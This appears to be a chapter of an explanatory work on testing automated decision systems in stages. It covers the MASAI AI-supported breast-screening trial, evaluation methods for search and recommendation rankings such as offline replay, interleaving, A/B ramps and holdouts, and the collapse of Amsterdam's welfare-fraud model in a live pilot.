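Breast screening has a check on its mistakes that the spending algorithm lacked. A cancer that the readers miss often causes symptoms within a year or two, the woman sees a doctor, and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. Doctors call a cancer found between screening rounds an interval cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in south-west Sweden, used the number of interval cancers to judge a routing rule. Software scored each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

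The European standard is for two radiologists to read each screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report, is a 2023 safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues. It cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In the Swedish region that ran the trial, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. Either can send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. Breast radiologists are scarce, and the second reading takes more of their time even though nearly all the images they read show no cancer.

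### How the score divided the readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 105,934 women who came for screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Another 172 declined to take part. A random number generator assigned half the participants to standard double reading without AI and half to a group whose images went first to Transpara, a commercial program. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, which included over 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. Some of the training labels marked where cancers had been visible on earlier images but radiologists had missed them.

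The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The scale was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% received a 10.

Radiologists saw the score from the start, in their list of cases and beside the image. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were to display only after finishing their own reading. It flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists were to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false.

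The escalation threshold therefore determined whether one or two radiologists read an image, and every image had a human reader. The practical reason, according to Lång and colleagues, is that having a radiologist make the final decision satisfies existing medical and legal requirements, while the law and ethics of letting AI read alone are unsettled. As a safe default, images went to standard double reading when the program failed to produce a score, which happened for 368 examinations.

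The safety analysis breaks down the cancers found among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Across the whole trial, radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. These totals include two readings for every consensus meeting. A rule that keeps one reader for every image can save at most about half the work, so the reduction was close to the limit. Lång and colleagues estimate that the saving among the first 80,000 women was 4.6 months of one radiologist's time, assuming a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour.

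In studies of recorded images before the trial, the same version of the program gave 87–90% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10. The researchers could halt the trial if detection in the AI group fell to about 3 cancers per 1,000 women, against the usual 5. They needed 80,000 women to tell those two rates apart reliably, so the check came in September 2022, when three-quarters of the participants had already been screened. Until then, the main safeguard was the overall recall rate, a crude but quick indicator that they watched throughout the trial because a drop could mean that readers were missing cancers.

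### Finding more cancers and missing fewer

The results below come from the 2025 paper and from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2026), which reports the trial's main result.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
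| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and only seven more women had a false alarm. The routing cannot have caused the increase, because images with a score of 10 got two readings, the same as every image in the control group, and all the others got only one. The extra detections must have come from a change in how radiologists read the images, most plausibly because they saw the scores and the marks. The trial tested all the parts together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

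Screening aims to reduce deaths from breast cancer and the need for harsh treatment, without treating too many women unnecessarily. Detecting more cancers doesn't always serve that aim, because some grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the woman. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery that only harms her. A biopsy will still confirm the cancer, so it counts as a success in the detection rate and would in the program's training data too.

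Hernström and colleagues checked for overdiagnosis by looking at the types of cancer found, mainly cancers in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The AI group had 68 of these and the control group had 45, but, reassuringly, each group had three of the lowest-grade ductal ones, which are the most likely to be harmless. The invasive cancers are harder to interpret. Of the 53 extra ones in the AI group, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade, but the AI group also had more of some dangerous types, including 16 triple-negative cancers compared with 6 in the control group.

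In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes it as a sign of real benefit that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a slow cancer that was never going to spread would look the same at diagnosis as a dangerous one caught early, so a tumour's size and stage can't show which kind it was.

Interval cancers are a closer measure of what screening is meant to prevent. Harmless cancers seldom cause symptoms that lead to their being diagnosed between screenings, so finding more of them at screening does little to lower the interval cancer count. Interval cancers also generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Because the AI group needed much less reading, the trial's main hypothesis allowed up to 20% more interval cancers than in the control group. The researchers observed 12% fewer,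 with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the 20% margin, so AI-supported reading met the trial's standard for being "non-inferior". The data do not establish that it reduces interval cancers, although ecancer, an oncology news site, reported that it "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening.

The counts behind these rates are small, about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers and was followed by 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Chance could account for part of the gap. The rest must be cancers that would have surfaced later, perhaps at the next screening, and cancers that would never have surfaced. Detecting a cancer that would have surfaced later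 benefits the woman if earlier treatment helps her, while detecting one that never would have is overdiagnosis. If most would have surfaced later, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

The gain in sensitivity has the same weakness. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338/420 (80.5%) for the AI group and 262/355 (73.8%) for the control group. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 338/431 (78.4%). More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the higher detection count, which harmless cancers would raise as much as dangerous ones.

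The characteristics of the interval cancers may be better evidence of benefit. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89), fewer larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) and fewer of the biologically more aggressive types (43 against 59). However, Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive only.

Even a perfect reader could not eliminate interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer, and in 82 cases they could see nothing abnormal even with hindsight. Software can also improve on the easier measure, cancers found at screening, without improving on interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*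 compared two versions on recorded Norwegian images. The version used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers, and a newer version gave it to 93.5% and 44.5%. A programme that judged the update on screen-detected cancers alone would have called it a clear advance, although it had improved only at flagging cancers that radiologists already caught.

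The trial's planned outcomes do not include deaths, which are rarer than interval cancers and take longer to appear. Detecting a difference in mortality would need a much larger or longer study. The effect on the next screening round is unknown, and a cost analysis was still under way in 2025. The researchers recorded no data on race or ethnicity, so they can't say whether the rule served all groups equally well. All the reading took place at one unit, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

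### When the suggestion is wrong

When only one radiologist reads an image, it matters more whether that person would notice the software's mistakes. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists and 50 archived mammograms. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks, and saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

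| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its readers only on such cases would not learn who would reject a wrong one. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced readers gave median ratings of nine out of ten for the AI's accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill. The study's results probably overstate the danger in a clinic, because no patient depended on the answers and the readers had to choose an exact category, which is a finer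 judgement than deciding whether to recall a patient.

A later experiment on brain scans found a stronger protective effect of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false alarms. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group is very few, and a false alarm is easier to resist than a falsely low score because it marks a particular spot the reader can inspect.

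In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women flagged as extra high risk, although their instructions favoured recall. Lång and colleagues conclude from the unchanged false-positive rate that the AI introduced no harmful automation bias. But that rate measures only one kind of error. A reader who relaxed too much after seeing a low score would miss cancers and, if anything, raise fewer false alarms.

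The researchers had hoped to make use of the bias. They expected readers to be more reluctant to recall a woman if they knew her image was low risk, and to look harder if they knew it was high risk. The interval-cancer result suggests that this trade-off was acceptable overall. But finding a cancer in the group with scores of 1 to 7 took about 5,000 readings, and readers may become less attentive over years of such work, just as people who approve a long run of harmless requests from a software agent may stop reading them. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow once the method has a reputation for safety.

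Some designs don't show radiologists the AI's result until after they have read the image. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. Images above a set AI risk score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This protects the readers' independence, but it gives up the reduction in reading work that was MASAI's main attraction.

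### Whether unaided skill fades

Long use of AI could also leave readers less able to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths and AI can mark suspected ones on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at several Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using it routinely. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, reports that the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an article also carried by The Hospitalist, that the doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

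The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have caused some or all of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Patients who had colonoscopies without AI may also have differed before and after the centres introduced it. In the Polish data, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high for patients aged 60 or over as for younger ones. The association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

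A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with it, and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) of at least 5 mm. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share was 31.9%, then 39.5%, then 36.3%. After adjustment for patient characteristics, their share in the last phase was no different from the first. For the six experienced doctors, the shares were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

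The two studies contradict each other less directly than their headlines suggest. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill might be temporary. Another possible reason for the difference is that the experienced Norwegians never came to depend on AI, since it did not raise their detection rate even while they were using it. The Norwegian trial was also too small to exclude a moderate effect. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and because there was no comparison group, ordinary learning over two years could have hidden a decline.

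Trainees may be a separate case. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

None of this work measured radiologists, and searching a video differs from reading a still image. MASAI can't fill the gap, because its radiologists still read regularly without AI. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group, so about half their sessions were unaided double reading. A programme that adopted the rule for every woman would remove that practice, and its readers' unaided skill could then decline in a way the trial could not have detected.

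### Leaving low-risk images to the machine

The trial supports the rule it tested fairly well. A Swedish screening unit using this program and these readers, with at least one radiologist reading every image, cut its readings by 44% and can be reasonably confident that interval cancers did not rise by more than a fifth. The obvious next saving would be to stop reading the images with scores of 1 to 7. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, that would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings but missed 6 of the 244 cancers found. At 50 images an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours on these images for each cancer they found there. Under the cost rule for escalation, a health service could well decide that this time was better spent elsewhere.

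But six is only the number of cancers that single readers found when they could see that the score was low, and they may have missed others. Radiologists also consider symptoms, which the program did not take into account. Of the 440 women with scores of 1 to 9 whom they recalled, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. A machine-only rule would need another way for those women to reach a doctor.

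MASAI's safety margin would not have covered machine-only reading of low-scoring images either. If no radiologist had read the images scored 1 to 7, and the cancers found in them had all surfaced within two years, the full trial would have had about eight more interval cancers, giving roughly 90 in the AI group against 93 in the control group. The AI group would still have had slightly fewer, but the confidence interval would have extended to about 29% more interval cancers, so the rule would have failed the 20% test. A trial of machine-only reading would therefore need to be larger than MASAI or use a looser margin.

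Random audits of low-scoring images could supply part of the evidence, but slowly. If about one in 5,000 of these images shows a detectable cancer, radiologists would have to spend 300 hours reading about 15,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The cancer registry would still record interval cancers without this extra reading, but while two years of diagnoses accumulated, the machine would clear another two years of images on its own.

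## Search and recommendation: from recorded data to live experiments

A breast-screening programme waits about two years to learn which cancers its readers missed, whereas a search company sees its users' clicks within seconds and can try a change on millions of people within a week. Companies that run search engines and recommendation services have therefore had a lot of practice at testing in stages. But fast feedback can mislead, as an accident at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, showed.

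### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing, in which a random group of users got a changed version while the others kept the old one. A bug in the changed version produced very poor search results. Microsoft tracked Bing's progress by its share of all web searches and by its revenue, and the bug appeared to improve both. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%.

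People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, which raised the query count. The advertisements were no better than before, but they looked more relevant beside bad results, so people clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere. The short-term figures were a poor guide for Microsoft because they favoured making the search results worse.

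To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into its parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't show a change's effect in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. Sessions per user should rise if satisfied people come back more often, and Bing made this measure a key part of its main criterion for judging experiments. Total queries can easily rise even when sessions per user fall. For example, if bad results raise queries per session by 20% and cut sessions per user by 8%, total queries go up by about 10%.

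Sessions per user is still a proxy, but a later experiment supports it. When Microsoft deliberately degraded Bing's results, users first put more effort into rewording their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment in a summary of what experimenters from 15 online platforms know about short and long tests. Because the loss of confidence was gradual, a very short test might have missed it even with the right measure.

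### Replaying recorded clicks

Most ranking changes start with an offline test. At Netflix, the team might train 100 variants of an algorithm on data from up to two days ago, have each variant rank the catalogue for a sample of members, and check how high it placed the videos those members went on to play (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015). At Airbnb, such a test takes one or two hours. Offline tests can rule out variants that are plainly bad at predicting what people choose.

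The records favour the system that produced them, because people can only click on what they see. Suppose a new algorithm's top choice for a member is a film that the old one never showed her. She might have loved it, but the log has no record of her playing it, so the test counts the recommendation as a miss. The more a new algorithm differs from the old one, the more of its good recommendations the test counts as misses.

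Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to items that the old system seldom showed. If the old system showed a listing in 1% of searches and the new one would show it in 50%, each recorded booking of that listing counts 50 times. The correction is right on average but very noisy, because a single chance booking also counts 50 times, and it can't help with a listing that the old system never showed. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, add that it is difficult to work out how likely a complex search engine was to show each item, and that the usual offline score for ranking quality is often inconsistent with the booking rate. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say Netflix relied heavily on offline tests "for lack of a better option", although the tests predicted live results less well than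 the company would have liked. Outside commerce, a live pilot in Amsterdam overturned the offline results of the city's welfare-fraud model.

When an offline test predicts live results poorly, most of the apparent gain from a wide search doesn't carry over to live use. If a team scores many candidates offline, the scores are normally distributed, and the team keeps the top 5%, those candidates will average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. If the offline score has a correlation of 0.3 with the live result, their average live gain is 0.3 × 2.06, or about 0.62 standard deviations. Any noisy proxy shrinks gains in this way, and the correlation is the slope relating live gain to offline gain when both are measured in standard deviations.

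Searching harder does not help much. Keeping only the top 1% raises the offline average to 2.67 and the live gain to 0.80. A test with a correlation of 0.6 would yield a live gain of 1.24 from the top 5%. The team could match that with the weaker test only by keeping the best candidate in about 20,000, and only if the relation between the two scores holds among such extreme candidates, where proxies tend to fail. A team with limited time should usually improve the test before it adds candidates.

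### Mixing two rankings in one list

Airbnb's users typically travel only twice a year and may search for days before they book, so an A/B test there takes weeks. The company wanted a faster step between offline evaluation and A/B testing. Airbnb's *Beyond A/B Test* describes a sequence in which rankings that do reasonably well offline go on to interleaving, and only the promising ones reach an A/B test.

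Interleaving shows each user a single list that mixes the results of two rankings. Suppose the old ranking of five listings is a, b, c, d, e and the new one is b, c, a, f, g. A coin toss puts the old ranking first. The software takes the highest listing from each ranking that isn't yet in the mixed list, which gives a from the old ranking and b from the new one. They differ, so they enter the list as a competing pair. The next listing from both rankings is c, so it enters the list once, and a booking of it counts for neither ranking. The next pair is d and f, so the user sees a, b, c, d, f. If she books f, the new ranking wins, and if she books d, the old one does. Since the coin is equally likely to put either ranking first, neither benefits on average from having its listings higher on the page. The experimenters then compare how many users favoured each ranking.

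Interleaving needs far less data than an A/B test, partly because the same person compares both rankings on the same search. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) gives another reason. People who see only the worse ranking may still click on something in it because they have nothing better to choose. In a mixed list, they click on the better items instead, which widens the difference in clicks between the two rankings. The paper's proof applies when users stop looking once they have found something relevant enough.

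Zhang and colleagues estimate that interleaving needs about one-fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test. DoorDash, the delivery company, has collected several firms' estimates of the gain in sensitivity: about 100-fold for Netflix, 60-fold for Amazon, 10- to 50-fold for Etsy and 100- to 500-fold for its own version. These are the companies' own figures, and some rest on little evidence, such as Amazon's, which comes from ten A/B tests. According to Spotify's *What is Interleaving?*, a team can judge a ranking change in hours or days instead of weeks. When Airbnb tested a deliberately bad ranking that moved a random listing to the top, interleaving revealed the harm with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic, while the A/B test took weeks. An offline test would have had trouble judging any listing that the old system had not shown.

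Zhang and colleagues compared interleaving with A/B tests of the same or nearly the same ranking. Across 29 pairs, the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. The underlying agreement is probably stronger, because chance errors in both tests lower the correlation. Still, a team that relied on interleaving alone would have been wrong about the direction nearly one time in five.

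In one of the disagreements, the mixed list gave a misleading result. Airbnb tested a ranking that moved some listings up to serve a goal other than bookings, and it wanted to do this without losing bookings. Interleaving indicated a substantial loss, but the A/B test found no change. In the mixed list, users could compare the promoted listings with more attractive ones from the old ranking, and they chose the latter. This competition makes interleaving sensitive, but it was absent for users who saw only the new ranking, and they booked just as often as before.

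Airbnb addressed this by showing each user one complete ranking and computing the other in the background. If someone books a listing that the unseen ranking would have placed much lower, the displayed ranking gets the credit. Across 30 experiments, this method's estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the A/B results, and it was 15 to 100 times as fast as an A/B test, depending on the measure. Its weakness is that both rankings draw on the user's latest clicks, so the one that uses them better can get credit for interest that the other aroused.

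Interleaving also can't measure how a ranking affects customer retention. Every user sees results from both rankings, so if a user cancels a subscription a month later, nobody can tell which ranking was responsible.

### Randomised tests and gradual release

In an A/B test, each user stays on one version, so experimenters can compare everything users do afterwards. Netflix ran such tests on members for two to six months and compared how much they watched and how many cancelled. This catches an error that earlier stages miss, because a new row of recommendations may attract many plays of films that members would have found elsewhere on the site anyway. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that many changes improved one part of the product in this way without raising total viewing or retention.

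Retention is close to what a subscription business wants, but detecting a small change in it takes millions of members. Suppose about half the members stay through the test period. With n members in each group, the difference between the two retention rates varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.5/n). By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times that. Setting 1.96 × √(0.5/n) equal to 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, gives an n of about 1.9 million, in line with the 2 million per group that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt mention. Even then, a real improvement of a tenth of a point would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance, Netflix would need nearly 4 million members in each group. So the company also relied on hours watched, which correlated strongly with retention and changed more readily.

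An A/B test is most precise when half the users get the new version, but that exposes many people to an untested change. Companies therefore start with a small share of users and gradually increase it. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) examined how LinkedIn did this in over 5,000 experiments a year. On average, teams took four steps of about six days each and spent nearly as long at 5% of users as at 50%.

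Xu and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the small steps are meant to catch disasters and are poor at measuring subtler effects. If a share q of users gets the new version, the variance of the measured effect is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), so it is more than five times as large at 5% as at 50%. A slow ramp can also do more damage than a fast one. If a change lowers revenue by 1%, running it for two weeks at 10% of users costs 1.4% of a day's revenue and, in LinkedIn's experience, still fails to reveal the problem, while running it for two days at 50% reveals the problem and costs 1% of a day's revenue.

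Their algorithm recommends when to increase the share of users who get the new version, through steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. For each important measure, it multiplies the size of the effect by the share of users whom the feature affects and by the share who would get the new version at the next step. The release can go ahead if each result is below the limit set by that measure's owner. Large rises count as risks, as large falls do, because LinkedIn had seen many apparent improvements turn out to be bad. A rule like that could have stopped Bing's bug. At the 50% step, however, the algorithm holds a change back only for significant falls, so a suspicious increase in revenue would no longer block it unless a person or another warning intervened.

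The algorithm also favours speed. For a single measure, it allows up to a 20% chance of clearing a change that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of stopping one that is safe. LinkedIn accepted this because it had other ways to spot bad experiments quickly.

When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments, the algorithm stopped 29% of them before they reached 50%, and nearly a third of those stops came at the 1% step. The rest reached 50% in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. The 29% is not an estimate of how many of LinkedIn's changes were harmful, because the sample included only experiments that had run at 50% for at least a week, which excluded any that people had stopped early, and many of those the algorithm flagged were probably meant to move the measures. After the 50% step, LinkedIn sometimes adds a day or less at, say, 75% to check that its servers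 can handle the load, since no comparison between two groups of users would reveal an overload.

### Holding a group back for months or years

Most A/B tests last two weeks or less. To find out whether an effect lasts, a company can keep a small group of users, called a holdout, on the old version after everyone else has moved on. A typical LinkedIn holdout covers 5% of users for more than a month. Engineers have to spend time maintaining the old version, and if the change is good, the people in the holdout go without it. Xu and colleagues say most holdouts at LinkedIn ended without anyone learning anything, and they recommend them only where a team has reason to think users' reactions will change.

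Sigerson and colleagues collected several cases in which they did.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group | After a month, more activity on most measures (impressions up about 0.4%) | After two years, less activity |
| Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
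| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the holdout |
| Pinterest introduced badging | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

Facebook's ranking formula included quality terms that counted against low-quality posts. Switching off the terms for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to carry advertisements had the largest effects. If the companies had acted on the early results, Facebook would have let clickbait back in and abandoned its better notifications, and YouTube would have kept promoting tabloid videos.

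The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted consider such reversals rare. Microsoft's experimenters once reported that they could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the other direction. In an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on checking proxy measures, cites another figure from these tests, in which the later data supported only 79% of the launches that the two-week predictions recommended.

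Both figures can be true because most variants aren't worth launching. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 variants qualify for launch on the early data. On the later data, 79 of these still qualify, along with 29 that didn't before. The launch decisions then match for 950 variants, but 871 of those are decisions not to launch. The 79% is the relevant figure for a company that wants to know how often it will launch something it shouldn't.

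The high rate of agreement should be treated with caution for other reasons too. Two months is not very long. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the remaining effect halves each month, only about 28% of the full effect will be present after two weeks, and detecting it then takes roughly 13 times as many users as detecting the full effect. Companies also stop changes that look bad early on, so they have few long records of them, and systematic public evidence is scarce.

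Chance can also make short-run and long-run effects agree. If a group happens to contain unusually active people, its activity will look high in both the first week and the third month. Sigerson and colleagues note that analysts who put users into random groups and change nothing for anyone will still find a strong relation between the groups' short-run and long-run "effects". One remedy is to split each experiment's users in two, then measure the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other.

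The experts said that reversals were more common for changes to content quality or relevance, for games that extract more money from their players and for some price tests. In at least the first two, a company can improve a short-term metric at the user's expense. A short test that is reliable for the colour of a button may therefore be unreliable for a clickbait filter. Goodhart's law also applies here. One participant described finding that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then raising day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

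### When every stage reads the same measure

People often justify a sequence of tests by multiplying their miss rates, which is valid only if the tests miss failures independently. If each of three stages independently catches half of all failures, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, get through. But if all three use the same proxy, and half of the failures look fine on it, the later stages catch nothing new and 50% get through.

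Real sequences fall between these extremes. In the table below, each stage alone catches half of all failures, but the shared measure cannot detect some of them. For those it can detect, each stage's chance of catching a failure is independent of whether the other stages catch it.

| Share of failures invisible to the shared measure | Pass three stages | Pass five stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
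| 20% | 24.2% | 20.6% |
| 40% | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

If 40% of failures are invisible, two extra stages make almost no difference. Adding one test that measures something else, and catches half of the failures that reach it, would cut the share that gets through from 40% to 20%. Bing's bug was invisible in this sense. The A/B test measured queries and revenue correctly, so a larger experiment would only have confirmed the increases with more confidence.

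YouTube's recommendations once favoured videos that people clicked on, so a misleading title or thumbnail could earn a video more recommendations even if viewers left after a few seconds. A ranking full of such videos would have scored well in a live test that counted clicks. In 2012 the company shifted its emphasis to watch time. By its own account, the number of views fell at first, and it accepted the fall because watch time was a better sign that people valued a video. It later added other signals, including surveys of viewer satisfaction.

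Critics replied that watch time had a bias of its own. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who had worked on the recommendations, told the Guardian in 2018 that the system favoured sensational, divisive and conspiratorial videos because these kept people watching. YouTube rejected his method and his conclusions. In YouTube's own test, tabloid-style videos raised watch time for a few weeks but lowered it within three months, so a long enough test could expose them even though it measured only watch time. Such a test would still miss a conspiracy channel that kept its audience for years, because the channel would count as a success at every stage.

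In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to discourage passive viewing. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The company needed something it could count, so it gave weight to comments, reactions and reshares. Angry quarrels also produce many comments, so a live test that uses the same count to measure success will treat them as meaningful interactions.

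In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on documents leaked by former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen, that Facebook's own researchers had warned that the new weights rewarded outrage and that publishers and political parties were adapting their posts accordingly. Zuckerberg answered that the company had made the change knowing it would reduce the time people spent on Facebook, because research suggested that it was better for their well-being. He called the idea that Facebook deliberately promotes anger for profit illogical, since advertisers don't want to appear next to angry content. Zuckerberg was defending the company's motives, but the researchers had warned about the measure, which could encourage quarrels even if the company chose it with good intentions.

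The publishers' response also causes harm that randomising users cannot detect. While only 5% of users have a new ranking, a newspaper has little reason to rewrite its headlines. Once everyone outside the holdout has it, the newspaper changes what it posts, and users in the holdout see the new headlines too. The difference between the groups then leaves out most of the harm, however long the test runs. To estimate such effects, a company has to compare whole markets. Netflix did something similar for word of mouth, which also spreads beyond the people in a test, by comparing countries that had received a change with countries that had not. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe the resulting estimates as "quite unreliable".

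A series of A/B tests can also miss a slow decline if each new version is compared only with the last. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a ranking system whose clicks rose while retention and trust gradually fell. Each round of training reinforced whatever had attracted clicks in the round before, and the team took several weeks to notice. Pandey names no company and gives no data, so the case is only an illustration, but the mechanism is plausible.

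A useful extra stage would therefore measure something that the ranking doesn't optimise, such as users' answers to a survey a month later or human ratings of a random sample of what people saw. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), an account of a workshop with people from seven major platforms, reports that such signals have much unrealised potential but remain hard to use at scale, because the data are scarcer and of uneven quality and the trade-offs with other aims are complex. Unlike clicks, survey answers have to be requested, but a company can ask for fewer by using the survey only to judge the few changes that reach a full A/B test. If it also trains the ranking on the answers, the survey becomes part of the proxy, and the company needs another measure to check it.

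## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the pilot that ended it

Amsterdam's city government also tested a model first on recorded cases and then on live ones, but it had far fewer cases than a search company, and each concerned somebody's income. The model, called Smart Check, chose which applications for welfare benefits to investigate. It passed its offline tests after the city corrected a bias against migrants. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was biased in the opposite direction and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, so the city stopped the project.

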